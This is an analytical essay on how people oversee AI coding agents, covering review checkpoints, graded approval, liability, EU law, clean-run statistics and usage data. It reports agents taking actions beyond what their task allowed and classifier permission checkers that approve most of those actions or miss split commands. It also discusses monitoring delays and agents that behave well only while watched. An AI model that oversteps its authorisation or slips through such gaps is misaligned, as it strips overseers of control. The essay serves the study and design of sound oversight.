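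Developers can also build agents that stop and ask. *Agent-Native Applications* describes how a developer can require review before particular actions, and how the software that coordinates the agents can call for review when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting costs. A cost trigger is attractive because it depends on the amount of work rather than the number of tasks. If the agent must stop after every $100 of computing, a job that costs ten times as much will have ten times as many stops, without anyone having to add them. I think this defeats the arithmetic argument that checkpoints will thin out as tasks get longer.

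 The economics do survive, since somebody still has to answer ten times as many requests.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on a firm gaining an advantage when it skips a check that its rival makes, and a law that binds both firms removes that advantage. Mitchell and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight, including the ability to intervene and override the system.

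Liability instead makes a firm pay for the damage its unchecked agent causes. Suppose a check costs $200 in time and delay, one job in 1,000 contains a disastrous mistake, and the reviewer would catch 40% of those. The check then pays for itself only if a disaster costs the firm more than $500,000. The firm will skip the check if customers bear most of the damage, but may keep it if a court makes the firm pay. But Kulveit and colleagues expect regulation to lag behind AI, and expect companies to use their growing economic power to influence the state. Firms can also easily meet a legal duty to have a reviewer by adding a nominal checkpoint.

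Finally, developers could use the savings from cheap agent work to fund more review. If a person would charge $4,000 for the 40-hour job and an agent does it for $400, the developer could spend up to $3,600 on review without exceeding the person's price. At the same hourly rate, that buys 36 hours of a reviewer's time. Even in *AI 2027*, people who can manage and quality-control teams of AIs are "making a killing" in late 2026. Money may therefore be less of an obstacle than time and the supply of reviewers. Thirty-six hours of review would turn a job the agent finishes in five hours into a week-long one, which a developer with a fast competitor is unlikely to accept. And if firms and workers stop investing in skills that AI seems about to take over, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, fewer people will be able to review the work at any price.

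## The view that review points should stay fixed

People who favour fixed review points think a limit on unsupervised work should not loosen just because agents have improved, and that agents should wait when their reviewers can't keep up. If the developer's five-hour job takes a week to check, the developer could spend a week checking it. But "fixed" can mean several things, with quite different effects as tasks get longer.

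### What stays fixed

One option is to fix the amount of work between reviews, say at ten human-equivalent hours, which means 40 reviews for a 400-hour job.

The developer could instead fix a set of stages that always need a person's sign-off, such as the plan, any change to the customer database, and the launch. The software around the agent can enforce these stops, so a person reviews the most dangerous steps before they happen, even if the agent doesn't ask. But a 400-hour job may have no more of those steps than a 40-hour one, so the work between sign-offs can still grow tenfold.

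A company could also limit how much it asks each reviewer to check, and slow its agents down when reviewers reach that limit. With one reviewer and a limit of eight reviews a day, the 400-hour job and its 40 reviews would take at least five days, although the agent could finish alone in 50 hours. The limit is useful only alongside a rule on what people must review, because otherwise a company could stay under it by reviewing less.

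### Correction has to keep pace with damage

The case for a fixed limit is that k, the number of actions between reviews, can't grow, so the worst-case damage ρk grows only if the agent gains more access.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) use methods from safety engineering to reach a related conclusion in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long known that accidents can happen without any single part failing. Carlucci and colleagues apply this idea to a generic AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. They base the company on AI developers' public documents, enacted laws and published research.

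The company already has a fair number of safeguards. People ordinarily review the agent's code before it joins the shared codebase, and they approve commands that are not on a permitted list. Automated monitors read the agent's activity, and at least some agents run in sandboxes, which restrict what they can reach. Carlucci and colleagues ask whether people could still lose control, meaning that they could no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They use three methods:

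- Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) treats the published safety documents as a design and looks for missing parts, such as a decision that nobody has the job of making.
- Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) maps who controls what, and asks how each control could cause harm if somebody used it wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all.
- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) supposes that every control works as designed, and asks how ordinary variation, such as vague instructions or a hurried review, could still add up to a bad outcome.

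As they describe the company, its agents work on anything from short exchanges to day-long runs, while people check at discrete points in a task. The number of actions between checkpoints therefore "scales with task duration", which a fixed amount of work between reviews would prevent. This scaling is deduced from how companies describe their review process, and nobody has measured it here.

Monitoring happens too late to close the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe reviewing their internal agents' activity after a session ends. Where a company gives a figure for the delay, a person sees a flagged case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. The developer's agent makes ten calls a minute, so in half an hour it could make 300 more, including two or three irreversible ones at the average rate Anthropic reports. If the half hour starts at the end of a five-hour session, a mistake in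 the first minute goes unseen for about five and a half hours. By then, the reviewer may have already accepted the code.

Carlucci and colleagues count this as one of eight hazards. They say that the delay in detecting and stopping a safety-relevant action must be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity". This compares a time with a speed, but they presumably mean that people must be able to step in before the harm is done. If people can't, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its outputs until they can. If harm has already happened, the company must halt the agent, audit everything it did in the meantime, and redesign the system before restarting it. Detecting a problem isn't enough if the company responds too slowly. In one of their scenarios, safety staff correctly see that they need to shut an agent down, but the company's own procedure delays the shutdown until it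 is too late.

Safeguards must also "match or exceed" the model's capabilities and autonomy at all times. When they no longer do, the company has to improve the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover.

This rules out checking less often while everything else stays the same, but it doesn't require fixed review points. A company might comply by making its monitors much faster. It might also have to review more often than a fixed schedule would require, because an agent with wider access can do more harm between reviews.

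### Why a relaxed limit is hard to restore

Carlucci and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that a company that loosened its limits now would tighten them again if something went wrong. Their STECA analysis found about 50 points on which the published record is incomplete or inconsistent. For example, it identifies an executive who may allow temporary deployment of a model before its audit is complete, but nobody whose job is to pause or restrict a model when confidence in it drops. The company may have given someone that job without saying so. The contrast may also be less stark, since their table also gives that executive the power to restrict deployment when making decisions about scaling.

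Their FRAM analysis describes how limits could loosen without anyone deciding to loosen them. Over several months, staff grant exceptions to the agent's permissions and delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. They keep the review requirements the same as the number of code changes grows. Each choice is reasonable, but the same pressures lead to all of them, so safeguards that should back each other up weaken together.

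Review can become less thorough even when its requirements are fixed. A rule that one person must approve each change can stay the same for years while the time that person has for each change falls from an hour to five minutes. The limit therefore has to cover the amount of work or attention.

Some of the damage would also remain after the rule was tightened again. Reviewers gradually come to judge the agent's new code against its earlier code, tests and documentation, so any systematic errors in those start to look normal. Reviewers also get worse at reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", that operators of a more automated system lose the skills they need when it fails. A company that brought back strict review after two years might no longer have anyone who was good at it.

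Carlucci and colleagues have not shown that any of this happens at a real company. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but they had only public documents about how people are supposed to work. Their FRAM analysis leaves out agents that deliberately evade controls, and they decline to rank the hazards without data on how often each occurs. A language model helped generate some 250 accident scenarios, which they reduced to about 30 types. The analysis is therefore useful as a list of things to check inside a company, though it is a poor guide to how likely they are.

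### Success so far

If disasters are rare, the developer could offer only weak evidence of safety by pointing out that the agent has never caused one. A hundred jobs without a disaster would show only that the rate is below about 3%, and the developer would need about 3,000 to show with the same confidence that it is below one in 1,000. At 40 hours each, 3,000 jobs would take one person about 60 years of full-time work. A large company could collect that much evidence quickly by running many agents, but the next model would make some of it out of date. Carlucci and colleagues point out that behavior can change overnight when a new model is introduced, while the monitors remain tuned to the old one.

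A good record may also result from bad reviewing. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, notes that institutions learn only from the errors they detect. If 100 of an agent's 1,000 jobs contain a mistake, reviewers who catch 40% of the mistakes will record 40 failures. If they become rushed and catch only 10%, they will record 10, and the agent will seem to fail a quarter as often. A company that relaxed its limits in response would be doing so only because its reviewers were missing more mistakes.

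But this argument doesn't show where the limit should be. It is equally strong against raising the limit from ten hours to 20 or from 100 to 200, so the original figure needs some other justification.

### A ceiling on each reviewer's work

Reviewers' limited time could be a reason to keep review points fixed. Naito writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs people must review in a period, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewing time available. If V × L exceeds C, reviewers have to skip some outputs or rush them. There is some evidence of this from patent offices. When promotion left examiners with fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

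Hiring helps less than one might expect. If the reviewing load grows by a fraction g each year and capacity doesn't grow, the load overtakes capacity after

t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

years, where s is the ratio of capacity to load at the start. Doubling the number of reviewers doubles s, which adds ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 30% growth, that is 2.6 years. But if reviewing work grew tenfold a year, in step with METR's latest trend in time horizons, doubling the staff would buy only 3.6 months. Naito therefore proposes capping the load that reaches reviewers. One existing example is arXiv, the research archive, which in 2026 limited each person to two submissions a month.

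Naito's argument is about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anybody can submit as much as they like. A company, by contrast, decides how much work its agents do, so hiring might keep up, as Naito concedes it might for doctors using AI on a fixed caseload. A cap is also easier for a company to enforce because it can pause its agents. The argument is also theoretical. In Naito's simulation, which uses assumed growth rates, the cap delays overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewing capacity alone, and Naito presents it as a way to buy time.

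Reid and colleagues propose a version for companies that run AI agents. A company would set the maximum load each reviewer can sustain for each risk level and time period. It would track how long requests wait, how many a reviewer approves per hour, how long each review takes, how often reviewers escalate or override a decision, and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeded the limit, the company would have to delay the agents' work, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The limit is effective because these options don't include shortening each review.

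Reid and colleagues don't say how high the ceiling should be, but one of their tests could help to set it. The company takes ample time to establish the right answers for some past cases, then measures how many of the known problems reviewers catch under a normal workload. It could repeat the test with heavier and lighter workloads to find the point where reviewers start to miss more, and set the ceiling below that. Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access and roll back its actions.

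### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, so it does not set a legal limit for every company. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override the system or stop it safely, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

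Article 14 does not specify how often a person must check the work. Its reference to autonomy suggests that more autonomous systems need more oversight, but a company could provide that through better monitoring tools without adding review points.

The EU AI Act comes closest to setting a fixed review point in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule applies to each identification that someone wants to act on, so ten times as many of those identifications require ten times as many checks.

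The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 14 will now apply in stages:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
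|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists itself, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already under certain EU product laws, such as a safety component of a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

Systems in use before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many agents will never be covered. Judging by the high-risk uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the rules would cover an agent that sorts CVs but ordinarily not the agent rebuilding the website's accounts.

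### Routine work and lost output

A review every ten hours seems wasteful when the agent has spent those hours renaming files. It could even be dangerous. In the *Oversight Has a Capacity* model, safety peaks when the agent's guard refers only some actions to a person, because a tired reviewer misses more. That is a strong objection to reviewing everything, but a ceiling on each reviewer's load is meant to prevent that exhaustion. A company could also fix the total amount of review and devote more of it to risky work, though its rule would then closely resemble oversight graded by risk.

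Routine reviews can be useful. *Agent-Native Applications* notes that human input can keep an agent from putting a lot of effort into the wrong thing. A developer who discovers ten hours into a 400-hour job that the agent has misunderstood the task can save the remaining 390 hours.

Fixed points also limit what capable agents can do for people. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that the cost of oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work on their own. A reviewer who does eight reviews a day, each covering ten human-equivalent hours of work, can oversee 80 hours of work a day, or what ten people would do. Better agents don't raise that figure unless their work is also quicker to check. That is still a very good return on one person's reviewing, but a company whose agents could do the work of 1,000 people will not be satisfied with it.

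Naito answers that in fields where errors do severe harm, the number of failures matters more than the rate. If agents make half as many errors per job but do ten times as many jobs, there are five times as many failures. This argument is convincing when a single failure could be catastrophic. It isn't convincing for password-reset pages, where ten times as many pages with five times as many faults is probably a net benefit. The case for a fixed limit is therefore much stronger for an agent with access to an AI company's training systems than for one that builds websites.

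### Reviews that become rituals

The most worrying objection to fixed review points is that people will keep doing the reviews but stop paying attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code changes written by AI agents. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% came to approve more and 35% less. Some of the increased trust may have been justified, but the effort reviewers put into their comments suggested habituation. Fixed review points don't prevent this, and they could make it worse by adding repetitive reviews.

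Even an attentive reviewer can go wrong. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent's explanation usually comes with its code, so a reviewer tends to confirm that the code does what the explanation says instead of judging it independently. Reading the code before the explanation might help, but more time would not necessarily do so.

Defenders of fixed points have several remedies. *Habituation at the Gate* suggests rotating reviewers and having someone else look into long runs of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate friction at important moments and training people to recognise their own fatigue. Reid and colleagues would have people make some decisions themselves, which keeps them engaged and in practice. These are sensible ideas, and a company can plant errors to test whether they work for its own reviewers.

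One argument for keeping an empty review is that it is easier to improve an existing checkpoint than to restore one that has been removed. But an empty review can also make other people less careful. Carlucci and colleagues list diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that somebody else is dealing with the problem, among their causes of accidents. A developer who knows that a colleague signs off every change may read the code less closely. If that colleague has stopped reading it too, the company might be safer without the sign-off, because the developer would know that nobody else would check.

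## The view that people should monitor and intervene instead of approving steps

Some people think the number of checkpoints is the wrong thing to aim for, because a developer can approve a step without reading it. They would let the agent do most of its work without asking, and have the developer decide only at the steps where a mistake would do the most harm. The developer must then be able to see what the agent is doing and stop it.

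The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society, takes roughly this position. Its companion report on agents says in Principle 10 that people can't approve every action as chains of actions get longer. The developer's agent makes 3,000 tool calls in five hours, so approving each one would mean a decision every six seconds. The report instead calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. People can also watch the agent as it works, review its actions in batches, or use other AI systems to help. Companies can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

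Anthropic similarly advised policymakers in February 2026 against requiring humans to approve every action, which it said "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It recommended focusing on whether people can oversee agents effectively. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because it sells coding agents and approval prompts slow them down. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who replaced the prompts with an automated check shipped about 25% more code changes. The Singapore Consensus isn't fully independent support, because Anthropic staff contributed to it.

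The recommendation may still be right, but it is harder to enforce, because a regulator can see whether a company asked for approvals much more easily than whether its staff could have stepped in. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, suggests a way to test this. It gives credit for human oversight only if reviewers catch planted errors under a realistic workload and can block or reverse the action.

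Some evidence suggests that approvals alone are not enough. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure, all of which occurred at both autonomy levels it compares. The level of autonomy affected how far the damage reached and whether anyone could undo it. What users could see, stop and undo depended on the agent's setup as well as the model. But a collection of incidents doesn't show how often agents fail, so agents that ask for approval may still fail less often than agents that don't.

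### How graded oversight works

The developer first has to sort the agent's possible actions. *R-BED* uses four classes of reversibility: actions with no outside effect, those that software can reverse automatically, those that people can reverse only with effort or compensation, and those that nobody can reverse. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) also sorts actions by how much damage they would do if they were wrong. The developer needs both because how easily an action can be reversed doesn't determine how much damage it does. Nobody can unsend an email with a typo, but the typo hardly matters. A setting that makes customer records public takes a second to change back, but anyone who copied the records in the meantime still has them.

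The next step is to decide what happens to each class. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three levels. Low-risk actions run and go into a log, middling ones produce a notice with a short time to cancel, and high-risk ones wait for approval. For the account system, the developer might settle on these rules:

| Action | Can the developer undo it? | Damage if it is wrong | What happens |
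|---|---|---|---|
| Read the existing code | Nothing to undo | Very little | Runs, with a log entry |
| Edit a separate copy of the code | Yes, in a minute | Small | Runs, with a log entry |
| Add an outside software library to the test site | Yes, with some effort | Moderate | Notice, with 30 seconds to cancel |
| Convert the live customer database | Only from a backup | Severe | Waits for approval |
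| Email every customer | No | Serious | Waits for approval |
| Delete the backups | No | Severe | Always blocked |

The software around the agent first applies the rules that forbid actions, then the rules that allow safe ones. In the version that *A Two-Dimensional Framework* describes, a person decides on any action that neither set of rules covers, such as one the developer didn't foresee.

For the first two hours, the agent reads and edits code without notifying the developer. Then a notice appears about a library for checking passwords. The developer recognises the library and lets the 30 seconds run out. Before converting the customer database, the agent stops and shows the command, the number of records it would change, and the result of a trial run on a copy. The developer sees that the command would also reopen closed accounts, and rejects it.

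The agent can work on the login page while it waits, because the page doesn't depend on the database. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends building agents this way, so that companies have less reason to cut back on oversight to avoid delays. It also warns that reviewing irreversible actions afterwards may not be enough, however good the review is.

The notices are the weakest part of this design. If the developer is at lunch, a notice with a 30-second limit just records the action, so these notices are suitable only for actions that the developer could still undo after lunch.

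Some problems don't show up in any single action, so the developer also defines conditions that require the agent to stop and ask. For example, it might have to stop if the converted database has fewer customers than the old one, or if the job costs twice the estimate. Repeated attempts at forbidden actions are another useful warning sign. In the system described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an automated check blocks risky actions and tells the agent to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

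Finally, the developer needs a stop control that the agent can't tamper with. The Singapore Consensus says such controls should operate outside the agent's reasoning loop. It cites an IBM framework in which responses escalate from slowing the agent's tool calls to isolating sensitive resources and, only in critical cases, shutting the agent down permanently. But *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work when agents are very fast or their actions are irreversible. If the developer takes two minutes to notice a problem and press stop, the agent makes another 20 calls. Monitoring can replace approval only when the damage from those calls would be tolerable.

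Graded oversight needs far fewer decisions than approving everything. The developer would approve only the agent's 24 irreversible actions, which takes 72 minutes at three minutes each. But approval time still grows with the task, and a job ten times longer has 240 such actions, which take 12 hours to approve. The developer could reduce this time by grouping actions, such as by approving one email to all customers instead of thousands of separate ones.

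*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would require fresh approval only for external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments, because approval prompts stay meaningful only if they are rare. It says nobody has worked out how rare they should be. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that the right frequency is even less clear when one person supervises many agents.

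### How many clean runs are enough?

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is, so they could keep a capable agent under close supervision until they have evidence that it needs less. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing tool that works this way. Its agent can read files and edit the user's own workflow without approval, but must ask before submitting any job. The developers would want evidence that it can reliably resubmit repaired jobs without human correction before letting it do so unattended.

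How much evidence would that take? Suppose an agent fails in a fraction ε of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record can't rule out at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, so ε ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − ε is about −ε when ε is small. By this rule, 100 clean jobs can show only that the failure rate is below about 3%, and 300 clean jobs can show that it is below about 1%.

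Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use the exact formula to criticise a common practice of relaxing a gate after ten clean approvals. Ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. (That is an upper limit, not the probability that the next run will fail.) Taneja and Weber work for a company that makes a permission gate for agents, and they propose these thresholds instead:

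| Kind of action | Failure rate the operator tolerates | Clean runs needed in a row | Expected approvals to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing documentation or tests | 10% | 29 | 202 |
| Ordinary system commands | 5% | 59 | 392 |
| Changes to a program's business logic | 2% | 149 | 965 |
| Deployments, use of credentials, destructive commands | 0% | No number is enough | None |

The expected number of approvals is so high because one rejection resets the count to zero. It is also calculated for an agent that fails exactly as often as the operator will tolerate, and a better agent would need far fewer. To get 300 clean runs in a row, an agent that fails 1% of the time needs about 1,900 approvals on average, while one that fails 0.1% of the time needs about 350. Resetting the count is also a weakness, because a bad agent can keep trying until it has a lucky streak.

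Suppose each job like the developer's involves five changes to the live database. The agent would have to complete 60 such jobs without a mistake to reach 300 clean changes. If the developer then switches to a new model, those 300 changes are evidence about an agent that is no longer in use. Similarly, 300 successful additions to a customer database are weak evidence that the agent can merge two databases. For rare actions, the developer might never collect enough evidence before the model or the work changes.

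Starting again from zero is probably stricter than necessary. The developer could have the new model repeat the old tasks on a copy of the system, perhaps overnight, though this wouldn't cover new kinds of task. Taneja and Weber also mention pooling evidence from similar actions, or using a statistical method that counts a failure without discarding the earlier evidence. But their thresholds are minimums, because runs are rarely independent. Three hundred similar changes to one table in an afternoon are much weaker evidence than 300 changes spread across different projects.

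A more serious problem is that the gate's record covers actions that a person reviewed, but the operator needs to know how often the agent will fail when nobody reviews its actions. Taneja and Weber know of no way to learn this from the record alone. Reviewers can also approve failures by mistake. If they catch only 40% of failures, 300 approvals in a row rule out failure rates above 2.5%, rather than 1%.

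*Hedwig* (2026), a coding agent that adapts to its user, stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans in response to a simulated user who approved 95% of its requests. It still had to ask about security-sensitive files. A high approval rate may show only that the user is easy-going. People also could not use a clean record to detect an agent that behaves well only while they are checking. The Singapore Consensus's companion report does not cover agents that pursue misaligned goals, so its case for earned autonomy does not rule out this possibility.

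Even a sound limit on the failure rate applies to each action separately. At a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. That might be acceptable for documentation, but not for deleting customer records. Taneja and Weber therefore never relax the gate for the most severe actions, because those actions can't be undone however clean the record has been. For those actions, they agree with those who want fixed review points.

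### When the classifier is wrong

The main objection to graded oversight is that it depends on classifying actions correctly. If the classifier labels a dangerous action as routine, the agent proceeds and no one is alerted. A flaw in a widely used classifier can also do more damage than one careless reviewer, because it affects everyone who relies on the classifier.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents received 128 tasks, often with vague instructions, such as one to delete old experiment files that didn't say whose. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions the agents attempted that went beyond what the task allowed. They were not significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one, and stronger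 models didn't reliably help.

Simpler classifiers also have gaps. Taneja and Weber's gate applies fixed rules to one command at a time. It detected the danger when a single command downloaded and ran a program, but missed all three test cases that split these steps into separate commands.

All of these systems would miss some harmful actions that don't look risky, such as the file edit that exposes the password-reset codes. Claude Code's auto mode allows edits to project files without running its classifier, because developers can review and reverse them later. That protects the customers only if somebody reviews the edit before the page goes live.

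Supporters can reply that the alternative is a tired, fallible human. Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a plainly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is very large, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so careful developers would probably do better.

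The classifier did less well on real cases. In an earlier Anthropic test, it missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. The company concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

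Clearer instructions might help more than a better classifier. Of the 143 forbidden actions in Yang and colleagues' experiment, 132 broke rules that weren't in the user's request or anything else the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence stating which files or systems the agent could change, the checkers' miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and they also blocked fewer permitted actions. In 384 new runs with the added sentence, no agent attempted a forbidden action. However, the researchers took these sentences from the answer key, and a developer writing one from scratch would probably forget something.

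Codex's checker also made a mistake that graded oversight makes more likely. When the limits were stated, it correctly rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them anyway, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. Risk and permission are separate questions, so a developer who wants both to matter needs a rule that makes the agent ask whenever it lacks permission, even if the risk is low.

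Another option is to rely less on judgement. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes tracking how information flows through an agent's work and asking a person only when an action would break a written policy. For example, the developer could forbid the agent from sending customers' addresses to any outside service without approval. This makes it easier to predict when the agent will ask, but the developer has to think of each rule in advance, and it wouldn't catch a mistake in the login code.

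The developer can also limit the damage from a wrong classification. If the agent's account has no permission to delete customer records, the database will reject the command even if the classifier approves it.

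## Are checkpoints thinning in practice?

If checkpoints are disappearing, some people should be checking less than they used to. Some AI companies have published findings from their records of how people use their agents. In February 2026, Anthropic reported on Claude Code and on agents that its customers had built. The results give some support both to people who expect checkpoints to thin out and to people who expect oversight to change form.

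### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

The median turn, from when Claude Code started working to when it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly steady, but the longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

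The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more, or given it more ambitious tasks. Anthropic suggests that the later fall may have happened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

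Experienced users were more likely to turn on full automatic approval in Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 previous sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

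Anthropic's explanation is that a new user who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. Supporters of monitoring and intervening recommend the second approach. But the extra interruptions replace very few of the lost checkpoints. Suppose each turn contains five actions that need approval. Over 100 turns, a user who approves by hand has 500 chances to refuse. A user who switches to automatic approval loses all 500 and, on these figures, interrupts about four more times.

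How much protection that user has lost depends on how effective the 500 approvals were as a check. It may be very little, since the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of plainly dangerous commands. Only 32% of interruptions were to give the agent missing technical context or correct it. Other reasons included having already received enough help (7%), wanting to do the next step personally (7%), and changed requirements (5%). If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to give context or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

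Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. This is an encouraging sign that agents may ask for help as tasks get harder, though Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

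With customers' own agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's classifier overcounts human involvement, so both figures are upper bounds. They also compare different tasks in the same period, so they don't show that checkpoints were thinning over time.

### Who is in the data

The approval figures compare people with different amounts of experience rather than following one group as it learns. People who disliked the agent presumably stopped using it long before their 750th session. Everyone in the comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users might have preferred automatic approval from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also interrupt more because they take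 on harder tasks.

An influx of new users with short turns could hide longer turns among existing users. Suppose 100 people increase their average turn from 45 seconds to 60. If 100 newcomers with an average of 30 seconds join them, the overall average is still 45 seconds, even though the original users now leave the agent alone for longer on average. The steady median is therefore weak evidence that individual users' habits haven't changed.

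Auto mode has also become the default since then, so the 20% and 40% figures describe an older version of the product. Human approvals have probably become rarer.

A bigger gap is that the turn and approval figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a person is there to give instructions. They exclude, for example, an agent that a script starts every night. Anthropic says such non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity, and one would expect it to have the fewest checkpoints. A company could move half its agents' work into unattended overnight runs without changing any of the figures above.

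### Why run time can't be compared with METR's hours

At the time of the study, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes, while METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The first figure is the agent's running time and the second is human working time, so the roughly sevenfold gap doesn't show that even the most adventurous users were giving the agent only a seventh of what it could do.

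But the 42 minutes are how long the agent ran, and the five hours are how long a person would need to do the work. If the agent works seven times as fast as a person, it does about five hours of human work in 42 minutes, and there is no gap. At three times human speed, it does about two hours. Anthropic didn't measure the agent's speed relative to a person in these turns, so the size of the gap is unknown. Also, METR tests agents without human interaction, whereas a real turn ends whenever the agent asks a question or the user interrupts.

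Anthropic says the two measures aren't directly comparable, yet concludes that together they suggest people give models less freedom than the models can handle. That may well be true, but the smooth growth in turn length is better evidence for it. If people were already giving the agent all the freedom it could use, the longest turns should have grown mainly when a better model was released.

Comparing growth rates is somewhat safer than comparing levels. If the longest turns had kept pace with METR's latest trend, doubling every 3.6 months, they would have grown from 45 minutes in January 2026 to about three and a half hours by September. The evidence since January suggests much slower growth, although faster agents would also have shorter turns.

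### Newer records of turn length

Two sources provide some check on Anthropic's figures. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that logs their work with coding agents. Jellyfish's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses company records of Claude Code use from spring 2026.

| Source | Users | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
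|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to early 2026 | All interactive Claude Code users | About 45 seconds | About 42 minutes, down from over 45 |
| *AI Agent Autonomy*, spring 2026 | Companies using Claude Code | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues, January to September 2026 | Open-source developers using Claude Code | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

Jellyfish records turn length in whole minutes, with a minimum of one, so its median would be one minute even if most turns took 20 seconds. Its longest turns include time the agent spent waiting for other software, which probably accounts for some of the 94 minutes. Even so, these figures don't suggest that Claude Code users routinely left it alone for hours.

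New models may lengthen the longest turns only temporarily. In the Jellyfish data, the 99.9th percentile of turn length for Claude Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after people began using it, then settled near 90 by late April. The previous model had stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. Baumann and colleagues likewise found a fairly stable median and a fluctuating tail.

The median is misleading because agents probably do most of their work in much longer turns. In the *SWE-chat* data, 90% of Claude Code turns took less than a minute and a half, but the average turn was 3.5 minutes for requests to explain or test code and 6.3 minutes for requests to write it. Even using the lower average, those 90% of turns could account for at most about 40% of the agent's working time, though this estimate is rough because the averages may include other agents.

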